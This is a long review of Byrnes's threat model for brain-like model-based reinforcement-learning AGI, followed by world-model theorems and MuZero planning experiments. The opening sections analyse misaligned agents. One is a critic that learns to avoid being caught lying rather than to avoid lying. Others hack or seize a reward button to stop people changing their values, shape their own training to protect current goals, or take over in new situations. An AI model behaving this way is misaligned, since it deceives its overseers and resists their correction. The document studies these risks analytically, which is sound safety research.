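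**Influence on its own training.** An agent that understands how it learns could arrange its future experiences to protect its present goals, much as people put their phones across the room to be less tempted to check Facebook.

The first two problems could affect any critic that learns from limited experience, but the last requires an agent that can plan around its own learning. Most of Byrnes's examples come from human life. They make it plausible that a critic would go wrong in these ways, but they don't establish how often or how badly. Byrnes thinks the critic might sometimes come to match the sum of the rewards, especially with simple reward functions, but not reliably.

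### Demski's objection

Byrnes originally had a quicker argument for inner misalignment. He said that the critic and the reward function must differ because they take different inputs. Demski replied that this was irrelevant, because nobody wants them to be equal. A critic is correct if it solves the Bellman equation for the given reward function and world:

V(s) = maxₐ E[r + γV(s′) | s, a]

This is the condition TD learning works towards, with the added assumption that the agent takes the best available action a. A critic could satisfy the equation everywhere without using any of the reward function's inputs, just as a forecaster can predict tomorrow's thermometer reading from a pressure map.

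Byrnes conceded the point and reworded his claim to compare the critic with the sum of the rewards. The correction removes his quick argument, but the five problems remain reasons to expect a real critic to fall short of the Bellman solution.

A further difficulty is that the correct critic may be the dangerous one. In the example of the 20 lies, suppose the reward function penalises only lies that the supervisors detect. The critic that assigns low value to getting caught then satisfies the Bellman equation, but the developers would much prefer the erroneous critic, which assigns low value to lying itself.

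Byrnes describes a similar dilemma about wireheading, or gaining reward by tampering with the reward mechanism. A critic that predicts reward perfectly will rate a plan to hack the reward function very highly, but a critic that predicts reward imperfectly is misaligned by definition. He concludes that developers should care whether each change to the critic brings it closer to what they intended, even if the change makes it worse at predicting reward. Demski also looked for a standard beyond average accuracy. He tentatively suggested that a critic is aligned if its predictions are never catastrophically bad, or are so only with very low probability.

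Demski and Byrnes also discussed whether the agent would want reward. Demski thought it was dangerous to have the agent learn a model of its reward function, because this could lead to wireheading. Byrnes replied that reward acts like an outside editor. The agent judges imagined futures with its current critic, and if it does something that the reward function scores as bad, the learning rule makes whatever motivated that action less motivating in future. Such an agent may come to want reward for its own sake, as hedonists do, but it does not have to.

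*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023) makes the same point. If a supervillain is threatening to blow up the moon, someone who loves the moon would not want to make himself believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to his ceiling, because he judges that option by what he values now, and it would not save the moon.

Demski found this reasonable but called the situation "a big mess". He could not easily see how to give an agent evidence that would rule out the interpretation that reward itself is the goal, and he was reluctant to rely only on rewards for feedback.

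### Turner on what reward does

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, defends a similar view of reward in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it strengthens certain ways of thinking and acting. The agent need not become a reward optimizer, which he defines as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward.

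Suppose people reward a robot for putting trash in a bin. While it works, it is mostly thinking about trash, so reward strengthens its tendency to notice trash and put it away. Later it learns that a button produces the reward. Pressing the button would train it to press buttons and put away less trash, so if the robot cares about trash, it has a reason not to press the button.

Some learning methods provably converge on the policy that collects the most reward, but Turner argues that the proofs rely on conditions that real agents do not meet. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly passes value back from each state to its neighbours until the estimates settle. If a drug on the other side of the world brings enough reward, the method will eventually send the agent there to take it, provided that the drug's reward enters the calculation. A real agent can avoid ever trying the drug, and it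 could not try every action without soon killing itself.

Turner's argument undermines the simple story that training for reward automatically produces an agent that wants reward. It weakens Byrnes's argument much less, because that argument requires only a critic with some unintended goal. The trash robot could itself be dangerous if it cared only about trash. In a footnote to Turner's essay, his collaborator Quintin Pope says that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from using it to change its values.

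Byrnes and Turner differ on how closely an agent's goals will follow the reward function. Byrnes expects TD learning to keep pushing the critic towards better predictions of reward, including reward gained through loopholes, while Turner thinks the agent will probably settle on a goal that correlated with reward in training.

It isn't clear how far Turner's view applies to the assumed architecture. A note he added in 2023 says the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which train an actor directly. The original text says he had also considered a few model-based designs and thought the main lessons carried over, although the design would affect which values develop. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A planner makes gwern's position more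 plausible here, because an agent that can predict what the button does can consider pressing it without ever having done so. For the agent to choose to press it, the critic would still have to assign that plan a high value.

### Removing the features one at a time

In a draft for the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had called for more discussion of threat models, disagreed with some details of Byrnes's essay but thought it presented a good threat model to think about. He thought its main virtue was that it gave a relatively concrete picture of what AGI would look like and a plausible story of how people would build it and how it would cause problems. He added that the plausibility still needed work, because changes to the story could change which research is worth doing. The concrete picture also lets readers remove one feature and see how much of the argument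 still holds.

An agent without a planner acts only on learned habits. It can still exploit a badly written reward function, as one agent did in the boat-racing game Coast Runners by spinning in circles to collect points. But developers can usually fix this by changing the reward or the game and training again. Byrnes expects this method to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. If the agent had no planner, he would need a separate argument that the actor had learned to behave with similar foresight.

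The planner cannot work without a world model, so removing the world model also removes everything that depends on planning. Restricting the world model to one narrow domain would also block the cancer example, but the agent would then no longer be an AGI.

Without a critic, there would be no inner misalignment if the planner could simply add up its future rewards, as Demski suggested. The agent would pursue exactly what the reward function rewards, so any loophole in that function would remain. If the planner had to predict its rewards instead, the predictions could go wrong in many of the ways that a critic can.

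Instead of programming a reward function, developers could keep updating the reward with human judgements. Byrnes objects that human feedback is expensive, that people cannot always tell whether the agent did the right thing, and that an agent might obtain good feedback by force. He thinks it matters more what the reward can depend on. He believes rewards based only on visible behaviour and the state of the world will always produce badly misaligned AGI, and that the only hope is a reward that also depends on what the agent is thinking. He thinks human compassion works this way, but so does curiosity, which he expects to make matters worse, so a reward that depends on thoughts is not enough for safety. But if he is right that a suitable reward of this kind might exist, an agent could have all five features and still be safe.

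**No continual learning.** Developers could freeze all the agent's parameters before release, but Byrnes thinks an agent that cannot keep learning about the world would get nothing important done. They could instead freeze only the critic and let the world model keep learning. Byrnes agrees that this could help, because the critic could no longer learn to value exploiting loopholes in the reward function.

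However, freezing the critic would preserve whatever it had learned by then, which might already be wrong. Byrnes suspects that an agent would learn to avoid getting caught misleading people before it learned to avoid misleading them, because people get annoyed as a direct result of catching it. Which desires were frozen might also depend on accidents such as the order of the agent's experiences.

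Byrnes considers this a minor problem compared with what happens when the world model that the critic relies on changes. Suppose a frozen critic scores situations as 3 times people's health plus 2 times the happiness they report. In training, the two go together, and a good life with 1 of each scores 5. The agent then invents a drug that lowers health to 0 and raises reported happiness to 4. This scores 8, so the agent prefers it, although no parameter in the critic has changed. Byrnes thinks a similar problem would arise even if developers found the agent's concept of human flourishing, manually gave it a very high value and prevented further changes. The concept is a loose bundle of associations, and new technology can create situations that fit some of them but not others.

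Training before the freeze may also lack the cases that matter most, situations where the AI could take over. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, part of an advanced introduction to AI alignment, uses the term "distributional leap" for the move from training to such situations.

Freezing the critic may reduce the agent's ability less than Byrnes first thought. In 2021, he said the critic had to keep learning so that the agent could use new ideas and break problems into parts. In 2025, he said the loss of ability depends on how much planning can do without new habits, and he thought AGI could be very powerful even with limits on how its desires change. His later position weakens the case that the critic must keep learning, but a frozen critic could still have the wrong goals, so the danger does not depend on continual learning.

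A critic that keeps learning can correct its mistakes. In a comment on *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that something unfamiliar stops being unfamiliar once the agent has tried it. He makes exceptions for irreversible actions and for situations that the agent deliberately avoids. Both exceptions matter for the argument, because a takeover could be irreversible, and an agent with bad goals might avoid the experiences that would change them, just as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he won't start to want them.

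## Mathematical results on whether capable agents need a world model

Byrnes assumes that AGI will have a learned world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. This counts against the view of some researchers who have doubted that intelligence requires a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently just by sensing and reacting.

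In the theorem, a world model is a set of approximate transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chances that action a in state s leads to state s′. This is a narrow sense of the term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of model.

### Goals, depth and regret

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, where the agent always knows which state it is in. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal instead of a reward function, and it picks actions based on the goal and what has happened so far.

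The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and a goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its sequence. "Go to the bridge, then the square, then the office" has a depth of 3. A goal can also be a choice between sequences, in which case its depth is that of the longest one.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its regret, or failure rate δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to some maximum depth n, it must satisfy:

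P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves the goal)

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must achieve it at least 40% of the time. For any such agent with n above 1, the theorem says that one can work out an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

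The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent masters deeper goals or fails less often. This holds regardless of how developers trained the agent or what is inside it.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The proof is a procedure for finding each probability by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a tram from the bridge takes the commuter to the square with probability 0.8 and otherwise to the depot. An experimenter who doesn't know this probability gives her a goal she can meet in either of two ways. She can raise her left hand and then reach the square on at most 7 of 10 tram rides, or raise her right hand and then reach it on more than 7 of 10. She goes back to the bridge after each ride.

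She can't influence where the tram goes, so her best option is to choose the more likely alternative. The chance of at most 7 successes is 0.32 and the chance of more than 7 is 0.68, so she raises her right hand. The experimenter then changes the threshold from 7 to 8. The chances become 0.62 and 0.38, so she raises her left hand. Her switch at 8 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.8. Nobody has to ride the tram, because the experimenter only needs to see which hand she raises.

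A commuter with δ = 0.2 would have to make the same choices, because in both cases the worse alternative has less than 80% of the better one's chance. With δ = 0.5, she could switch at either 8 or 9, and the estimate might be 0.9. More rides make the estimate more precise. Each ride adds two sub-goals, and raising a hand adds one, so a goal with 100 rides has a depth of 201. With δ = 0.2, the error is at most:

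√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / (200 × 0.8)) = √0.002 ≈ 0.045

If δ were 0.9, the bound at this depth would be about 0.13, and the agent would need to handle goals of depth 1,601 to bring it back to 0.045. An agent that fails most of the time can therefore still reveal an accurate model, if it maintains that low success rate on extremely long goals.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. If the tram had a 0.001 chance of breaking down, the error at depth 201 with δ = 0.2 could be as large as 0.0035, more than three times the probability, so an agent could satisfy the theorem while treating breakdowns as impossible. This limitation matters because some of the events a general agent most needs to foresee are rare.

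Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.17 for the least-trained agents with goals of up to 10 repetitions, and 0.03 for the most-trained agents with goals of up to 600. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so the procedure seems to work even with somewhat incompetent agents. But each agent already had an explicit world model and planned with it, so the experiment doesn't show that a model-free agent would develop one.

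### Agents that the theorem leaves out

A second theorem in the same paper proves that an agent that pursues only immediate goals does not need a world model. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state at the next step, but not how likely. For example, if every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so one can learn nothing about them by watching a perfect agent choose.

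The main theorem doesn't cover specialists either, because its proof assumes an agent that is competent at a range of goals, although a fairly small set of the right goals is enough. A commuter who only ever goes to the office can get there by habit, and it may be impossible to learn anything about the tram to the depot from her habits.

The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that does badly at a new goal at first and then learns from its mistakes. The commuter has to choose the right hand before her first ride. AGI might instead start out ignorant about many tasks and figure them out as it goes, as people do. It would presumably have good models of the tasks it had mastered, but the theorem would not imply that it had a model of anything else.

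Richens and colleagues also assumed that the agent observes everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For the result to cover agents that act at random, δ must be below 0.5, because an agent that chooses a hand by coin flip always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. The error bound is also looser, rising from 0.045 to about 0.073 for the tram with 100 rides and δ = 0.2.

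The result for partly hidden environments is odder because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Suppose the commuter wears a blindfold. The goal has no deadline, so she can wander at random, keep coming back to the bridge and catching the tram, and eventually complete the ten rides without ever knowing where she is. She only has to get the first bet right. As Cifuentes points out, the result depends on stating goals in terms of the true states. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, the agent might not need to know the true probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. So the extension does little to show that a real agent, which has limited time and sees only part of the world, must model the hidden part.

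Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The original proof uses goals that an agent can satisfy in many ways. For example, seven successes in ten rides can come in 120 different orders. The goals in his version offer only two alternatives, such as reaching the square five times in a row or missing it twice in a row. This strengthens the theorem, because the result now applies to agents with a narrower range of abilities.

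### An implicit model and a separate module

The world model in the theorem is information that one can extract from the agent's behaviour. In the architecture that Byrnes assumes, it is a separate part that a planner uses. An agent could have the first without the second. For example, an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, though nobody could build one for the real world. The experimenter could recover all the transition probabilities from the table, but nothing in it predicts outcomes or considers alternatives.

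Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The states are also given in advance. A general agent would have to invent its own latent states, and the theorem doesn't say what they should be like. (A planner might not even need full transition probabilities, since MuZero's model is trained only to predict what matters for its planning.)

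They nevertheless conclude that the theorem favours explicitly model-based designs. If an agent has to learn a world model anyway, they argue, developers lose a major reason for avoiding one and may as well tackle the problem directly, with benefits for planning, interpretability and safety. But a developer could instead conclude that if model-free training on a wide range of goals produces a world model as a by-product, there is less need to build a separate one. Since Byrnes's prediction is about what people will build, the theorem gives it rather little support unless separate models have some practical advantage, such as learning from less data.

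### How much data a model can save

In some problems, model-based learners have an enormous advantage over model-free learners. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) constructs a family of such problems, each lasting H steps. The model-based learner receives a list of possible world models that includes the true one. The model-free learner receives the optimal policies and value functions for those models, and can observe a situation only through the outputs of these functions.

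The model-based learner can find a nearly optimal policy in a number of attempts that grows only polynomially with H. A model-free learner needs on the order of 2ᴴ attempts, or about a billion when H is 30. With far fewer attempts, on at least one problem in the family, it has at least a one in three chance of ending up with a policy whose total reward, which is at most 1, is more than 0.5 below the best policy's.

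The model-based learner does so well because each situation consists of many variables, each depending on only one other, so it can learn these simple rules separately. The model-free learner receives only scores, and it can't always recover the variables from them.

This is a strict definition of "model-free", and Sun and colleagues say that a richer set of functions could reveal the variables and avoid the exponential number of attempts. They also stress that having the true model on the list is a strong assumption, often much stronger than having the right value function. In small problems where the agent can keep everything in a table, their definition restricts nothing, and they cite earlier work that found the two approaches need almost the same amount of data. Their result also covers only the number of attempts, not the amount of computation, and planning in such problems can be intractable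 even with a perfect model.

Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, find a smaller advantage for model-based methods in a standard problem from control theory. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the controller's input, plus random noise, and the cost is quadratic. The first task is to estimate the value function of a given controller, as a critic does. One method fits a model of the dynamics and calculates the value function from it, and the other uses a form of TD learning. Given enough data, the model-based estimate always has the lower expected squared error. In one family of problems, the gap is at least proportional to the number of dimensions of the state.

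The second task is to find a good controller. Tu and Recht compare the model-based method with policy gradient, which adjusts the actor directly. For a system with 20 state dimensions, 5 inputs and a horizon of 50 steps, policy gradient needs at least a million times as much data as the model-based method to do equally well, ignoring constant factors. If it can compare its results against the exact value function, the factor falls to 1,000. If it is given exactly how much better each action is than the controller's average, the factor falls to 5. A good critic can therefore greatly reduce the data a model-free actor needs, but the analysis assumes these exact values are given, whereas a real agent would have to learn them.

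The assumptions for this second task are narrow. The system is stable, the objective does not penalize control inputs, and the controller can fully cancel the current state at each step. The comparison applies in the limit of infinitely many trials. As in the work by Sun and colleagues, the true dynamics belong to the class of models that the learner considers. A common rule of thumb is that model-based methods learn faster but end up worse, because errors in the model lead to bad decisions. Neither result tests the claim that they end up worse, which matters more than the claim about speed for an agent whose model of the world is bound to be wrong in places.

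### Replaying stored experience

An agent can also learn from less data by reusing its past experience. In experience replay, it stores each step it takes (the state, action, reward and next state) and later updates its value estimates from the stored steps. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, argue that replay can provide many of the same benefits as a world model.

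Dyna uses a model to generate imagined steps from states the agent has already visited. If the model is perfect and only reproduces the steps the agent observed, the updates are the same as in replay. An imperfect model makes some of the imagined steps wrong, so it should probably not lead to better learning than replay. In a small maze, van Hasselt and colleagues found that replay and a Dyna agent with a learned model improved by similar amounts as they did more updates per real step.

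The commuter could find her detour by replaying her stored steps, which include every stretch of the canal route. Replay lets her pass the office's value back along the route, even though she has never walked it from end to end. The closed bridge would cause more trouble, because her memory would still hold many successful crossings and she would keep learning from them until newer experience outweighed or replaced them.

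van Hasselt and colleagues also tested the idea on Atari video games. Earlier that year, Kaiser and colleagues had reported that an agent with a learned model of the screen could learn several of these games from little data, and had compared it with Rainbow DQN, a model-free agent that uses replay. In what van Hasselt and colleagues call a like-for-like comparison, Rainbow DQN scored higher than the model-based agent with less experience and less computation. This was a comparison with one model-based agent in 2019, so it says little about what later ones can do. But it does show that an agent's data efficiency may come from reusing its experience more often, rather than from having a model.

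A model has a clearer advantage when the agent uses it to choose its next action. In a complex environment, the agent's exact situation will rarely be in its memory, and even if it is, the memory holds only what happened last time, not what would follow from a different choice. Van Hasselt and colleagues gave an agent in a four-room maze a learned model and let it search ahead before each move. It generally reached its goals in fewer steps when it searched further. They also argue that model errors do less harm when the model is used this way. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent goes to look for it and gets the evidence it needs to correct the model, whereas an agent that trains on imagined trips through the shortcut may damage its value estimates without ever discovering the error.

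Replay is therefore a fairly good substitute for training in imagination, at least when the imagined steps start from familiar states. But it is a poor substitute for decision-time planning, which matters more for Byrnes's prediction. For example, an agent designing a new kind of microscope has no stored record of building one.

### Support for each of the five features

Of the architecture's components, the world model has the most mathematical support. A broadly competent agent must have learned how its environment works, and a separate model can greatly reduce the data a learner needs if the learner can represent the environment correctly. Neither result shows that the model must be a separate part of the agent.

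The case for a planner is weaker than the case for a world model. The theorem assumes that the agent already achieves long goals, but it doesn't specify how the agent does so. Planning helped in the maze experiment, but the environment was tiny.

The theorem does not involve a critic. Tu and Recht show that exact value estimates greatly help an agent that has no model, but their model-based method calculates its controller from the model, without a learned critic. Problems too large to solve this way may well require a learned critic, as Byrnes argues, but these results do not establish that.

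The theorem provides no support for the programmed reward function. The agent receives its goals from outside, one at a time, which is closer to following instructions than to pursuing whatever a learned critic assigns a high value.

The theorem applies to a finished agent in a world whose rules never change, and such an agent has no need for continual learning. Richens and colleagues do say that an agent will have to do some of its learning as it acts where it cannot feasibly learn the dynamics in advance, which is surely the case in many parts of the real world. But the agent could do that learning by keeping notes or by updating its parameters, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

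## Experiments with MuZero, which plans with a learned model

The theorems do not establish whether a separate, learned world model is worth building in practice. MuZero is the best-known agent that plans with one, and Byrnes mentions it when he calls his architecture a natural extension of existing systems. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero as a successor to AlphaZero, and *Nature* published the work in 2020.

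AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, and it searched ahead before every move. Its programmers gave it the rules, so the search could compute exactly which position each move led to, which moves were legal there and whether the game was over. MuZero is told which moves are legal in the current position, but when it searches ahead from there, it relies only on its learned model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the key difference between the two programs, since both search.

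### Three networks and a tree

MuZero has three neural networks, which learn together:

s = h(recent observations)

r, s′ = g(s, a)

p, v = f(s)

The representation network h turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a latent state s. The dynamics network g takes a latent state and an action a, and predicts the reward r and the next latent state s′. The prediction network f takes a latent state and produces a probability p for each action and an estimate v of the return from that state. The networks h and g make up the world model, while f contains both the actor and the critic.

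Before acting, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts with only the current latent state, and each simulation adds one more. A simulation follows actions down the tree until it reaches one the search has not yet tried from that state. The dynamics network predicts where this action leads, the prediction network evaluates the new state, and the search passes the result back to every action on the path.

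For each action, the search keeps the number of simulations that have taken it, N(a), their average return, Q(a), and the actor's probability for it, P(a). At each state, the simulation takes the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a))

Here ΣN is the total count for all actions from that state, and c is about 1.25. The second term directs the search towards actions to which the actor assigns a high probability, and it shrinks as the search tries them.

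Suppose an agent can go left or right, and its actor gives left a probability of 0.8. Four simulations have run so far. Three went left, with an average return of 0.5, and one went right, with a return of 0.65. The scores are:

left: 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 2/4 = 1.0

right: 0.65 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 2/2 = 0.9

The fifth simulation therefore goes left, even though right has the better average. The model predicts a reward of 0.1 for going left. The simulation then tries a new action, which brings no reward and leads to a state that the critic values at 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return from going left is:

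0.1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.262

The average for left falls to (3 × 0.5 + 0.262) / 4, or about 0.44. The new scores are 0.89 for left and 0.93 for right, so the sixth simulation goes right. (MuZero also rescales the averages to run from 0 to 1, which I have left out of the arithmetic.)

If the search ended there, it would have gone left four times and right twice. For the first half of its Atari training, MuZero picks its real action at random in proportion to these counts, so it would go left two thirds of the time. The actor is also trained to match these proportions, so its probability for left would move from 0.8 towards 0.67. A better actor then directs later searches towards better actions.

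To train its networks, MuZero takes a stretch of past play from memory, encodes the situation at the start, and steps the dynamics network through the next five actions it actually took, without using any later observations. At each step, training reduces the error in three predictions. The predicted reward should match the real one, and the actor's probabilities should match the search counts. The predicted value should match the final result in board games. In Atari, it should match the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate for the situation after them, discounted for delay, which is TD learning over ten steps instead of one.

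### Predicting only what affects value

This training doesn't require the latent state to resemble the real state of the game, or even to contain enough information to redraw the screen. (Dreamer's world model differs in this respect.) *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) explains why such a model can still be good enough for planning.

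Planning with a critic repeatedly calculates the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state after it:

E[r + γv(s′)]

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if this calculation gives the same answer in both models for every state and for every policy and value function in those sets.

The commuter's tram, for example, goes to the square with probability 0.8 and otherwise to the depot. Suppose she values the square at 10, the depot at 5 and the park at 9. The expected value after a ride is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. A model in which the tram always goes to the park also gives 9, so it is just as useful for deciding whether to take the tram, even though it is wrong about where every ride ends.

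Now suppose she changes jobs, so that the depot is worth 10 and the square and park are worth 5 each. The true expected value is now 6, but her model, whose errors were harmless under her old values, gives 5.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and value functions to the sets can only reduce the number of models that pass the test. With enough of both, only the true model remains. This fits the theorem about general agents, which shows that competence at a wide range of goals requires accurate transition probabilities. An agent whose critic keeps acquiring new values needs a much more accurate model than an agent with one fixed task.

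Leaving details out of a model can have practical benefits, though. In small tasks such as catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart, Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained to predict every state transition as accurately as possible. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models were too small to capture everything, as any model of the real world will be.

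### Board games and Atari

With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. This was a strong result because AlphaZero was given the rules of each game, while MuZero had to learn the model it planned with.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero on 57 Atari games, with 50 simulations per decision. They scored each game on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. MuZero's median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent, which was model-free. MuZero outscored R2D2 in 42 of the games. But it needed 20 billion frames of each game, which would take a person more than ten years of non-stop play.

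A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, needs less data because it reruns its search on old experience with its latest networks. With 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, its median score was 731%. The best model-free agent scored 431% with the same amount of data. Rainbow, a model-free agent that van Hasselt and colleagues had found to be better than an earlier model-based one, scored 231%, so their finding did not hold for the next generation of model-based agents.

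MuZero also failed completely at some games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, it scored 0, compared with 4,753 for the human tester and 2,061 for R2D2. Value equivalence may be part of the reason. If an agent has never scored a point, a model that always predicts zero reward fits its experience perfectly, so the model can learn nothing from reward and value. An agent that also learned to predict what it would see could still learn its way around.

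Schrittwieser and colleagues then varied the amount of search. In Go, they had trained MuZero with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but its play kept improving as they increased this to 10 seconds, and it stayed about as strong as AlphaZero, which searched using the exact rules. In Atari, performance improved only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero played well even when it followed its actor without searching. They suggest that the Atari model was less accurate than the Go model and that the actor had already learned most of what it could from search.

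Search mattered more during training. When Q-learning, a model-free method, replaced MuZero's search-based training in Ms. Pacman, an agent with a network of the same size learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. But MuZero learned an effective policy with only six simulations per move, too few to try all eight of the game's possible actions.

### Planning to learn and planning to act

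In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these two uses of search by building versions of MuZero that used deep search for only some purposes. They ran their tests on eight tasks: two Atari games, a small version of Pac-Man with changing mazes, three control tasks with simulated bodies, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a 9 by 9 board. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%.

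| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| Calculating what the networks should learn | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

Even the weakest version looked one step ahead during training, so it was not quite model-free. Deep search helped mostly during training. Searching in the final test added less than 10 points at the median, but it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up and balance a double pendulum.

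The search did not need to go very deep. Agents that looked only two steps ahead in training did reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. More simulations generally improved performance, but in many tasks too many reduced it.

MuZero is the standard example of decision-time planning, but these results somewhat weaken it as evidence that AGI will plan this way. In most of the tasks, search mainly helped train a good actor, and the finished agent performed nearly as well without it. One might object that the test was too easy. An actor can learn to act well without search if it repeatedly meets the same kinds of situation, but a general agent will meet many situations for which it has no good habits, and planning should help most there.

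Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Pac-Man mazes and then tested them in new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Searching with the game's real simulator worked better, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but even with the simulator, agents did much worse than they would have after training directly on the new mazes.

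The critic was part of the problem. In another experiment, Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the actor's suggestions. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the real simulator. The simulator made no mistakes, so the errors had to come from the critic, which seems to have been unreliable about the results of actions the agent rarely took. This looks like a simple case of Byrnes's prediction that a critic will be least reliable about ideas the reward function has never scored.

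These findings make the role of planning less obvious. Search does not compensate for an actor and critic that handle new situations badly, and it isn't clear how much a model adds when they handle them well. But each agent learned only one task, mostly in predictable environments where little was hidden. Hamrick and colleagues think many popular test environments may not require much sophisticated reasoning.

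### Away from the agent's habits

The world model is another possible weakness. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues cite a proof from *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) that a simplified version of MuZero's training error puts an upper limit on how far the model departs from value equivalence. To measure how close real MuZero models come to value equivalence, they trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a predictable version of Lunar Lander and 20 on Atari Breakout. They then compared the total reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually produced.

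He and colleagues found that the predictions were very accurate for one or two steps of the agent's usual behaviour, but the errors grew steadily with more steps, even within the 5 or 10 used in training. So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their training data.

Next, they listed every possible sequence of 4 or 8 actions from a given state and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error. Similarly, in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a model from early in training was bad at predicting how well the agent's later, better policy would do. This seriously limits planning, because a search can't identify a better strategy if the model wrongly predicts that it will fail.

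He and colleagues then let agents search without guidance from the actor. To isolate the world model, they also removed the critic and estimated the value of each state by playing out random actions in the model. This search worked in Cart Pole when it used the real rules. With the learned model, it did much worse there and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the actor's guidance, search with the learned model beat the actor alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

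The actor therefore saves time and also keeps the search close to the actions the agent usually takes, where the model is accurate. He et al. speculate that MuZero succeeds less because it discovers new plans in its model than because the model helps it represent values and policies.

The free search was a deliberately harsh test, since MuZero normally has its critic. Throughout training, agents that searched with the critic did substantially better than their actors did alone. The benefit was larger than Hamrick and colleagues found in most of their fully trained agents, possibly because search helps an actor more while it is still in training.

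Go is the best counterexample to this pessimism, since MuZero used its model well in searches a hundred times longer than those in training. But the rules of Go are few and exact, and self-play produces a great deal of relevant experience. Byrnes's agent is supposed to design a microscope that nobody has built, so it must plan actions far from those it usually takes, using a model of a much messier world. MuZero shows that learned models can support deep planning under good conditions, but it provides little evidence that they can support the kind of planning that makes Byrnes's agent useful and dangerous.

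### Successors up to 2026

Many later systems keep MuZero's basic method and remove one of its limits. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists several. Stochastic MuZero handles chance events, as in backgammon. Sampled MuZero can choose from very large or continuous ranges of actions, and MuZero Unplugged learns from recorded experience.

EfficientZero adds a training signal that might help with the problem He and colleagues found. Its model also has to predict the latent state the agent will assign to the next real observation, so it learns from every step, even those that don't affect reward. He and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to systems with extra signals like this one.

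*MiniZero* (2023) describes Gumbel MuZero as another way to make learning more efficient. According to He and colleagues, it plays Go well with as few as two or four simulations per move. Needing so few simulations makes a planner more practical, but it also fits the finding that much of MuZero's ability lies in its actor and critic.

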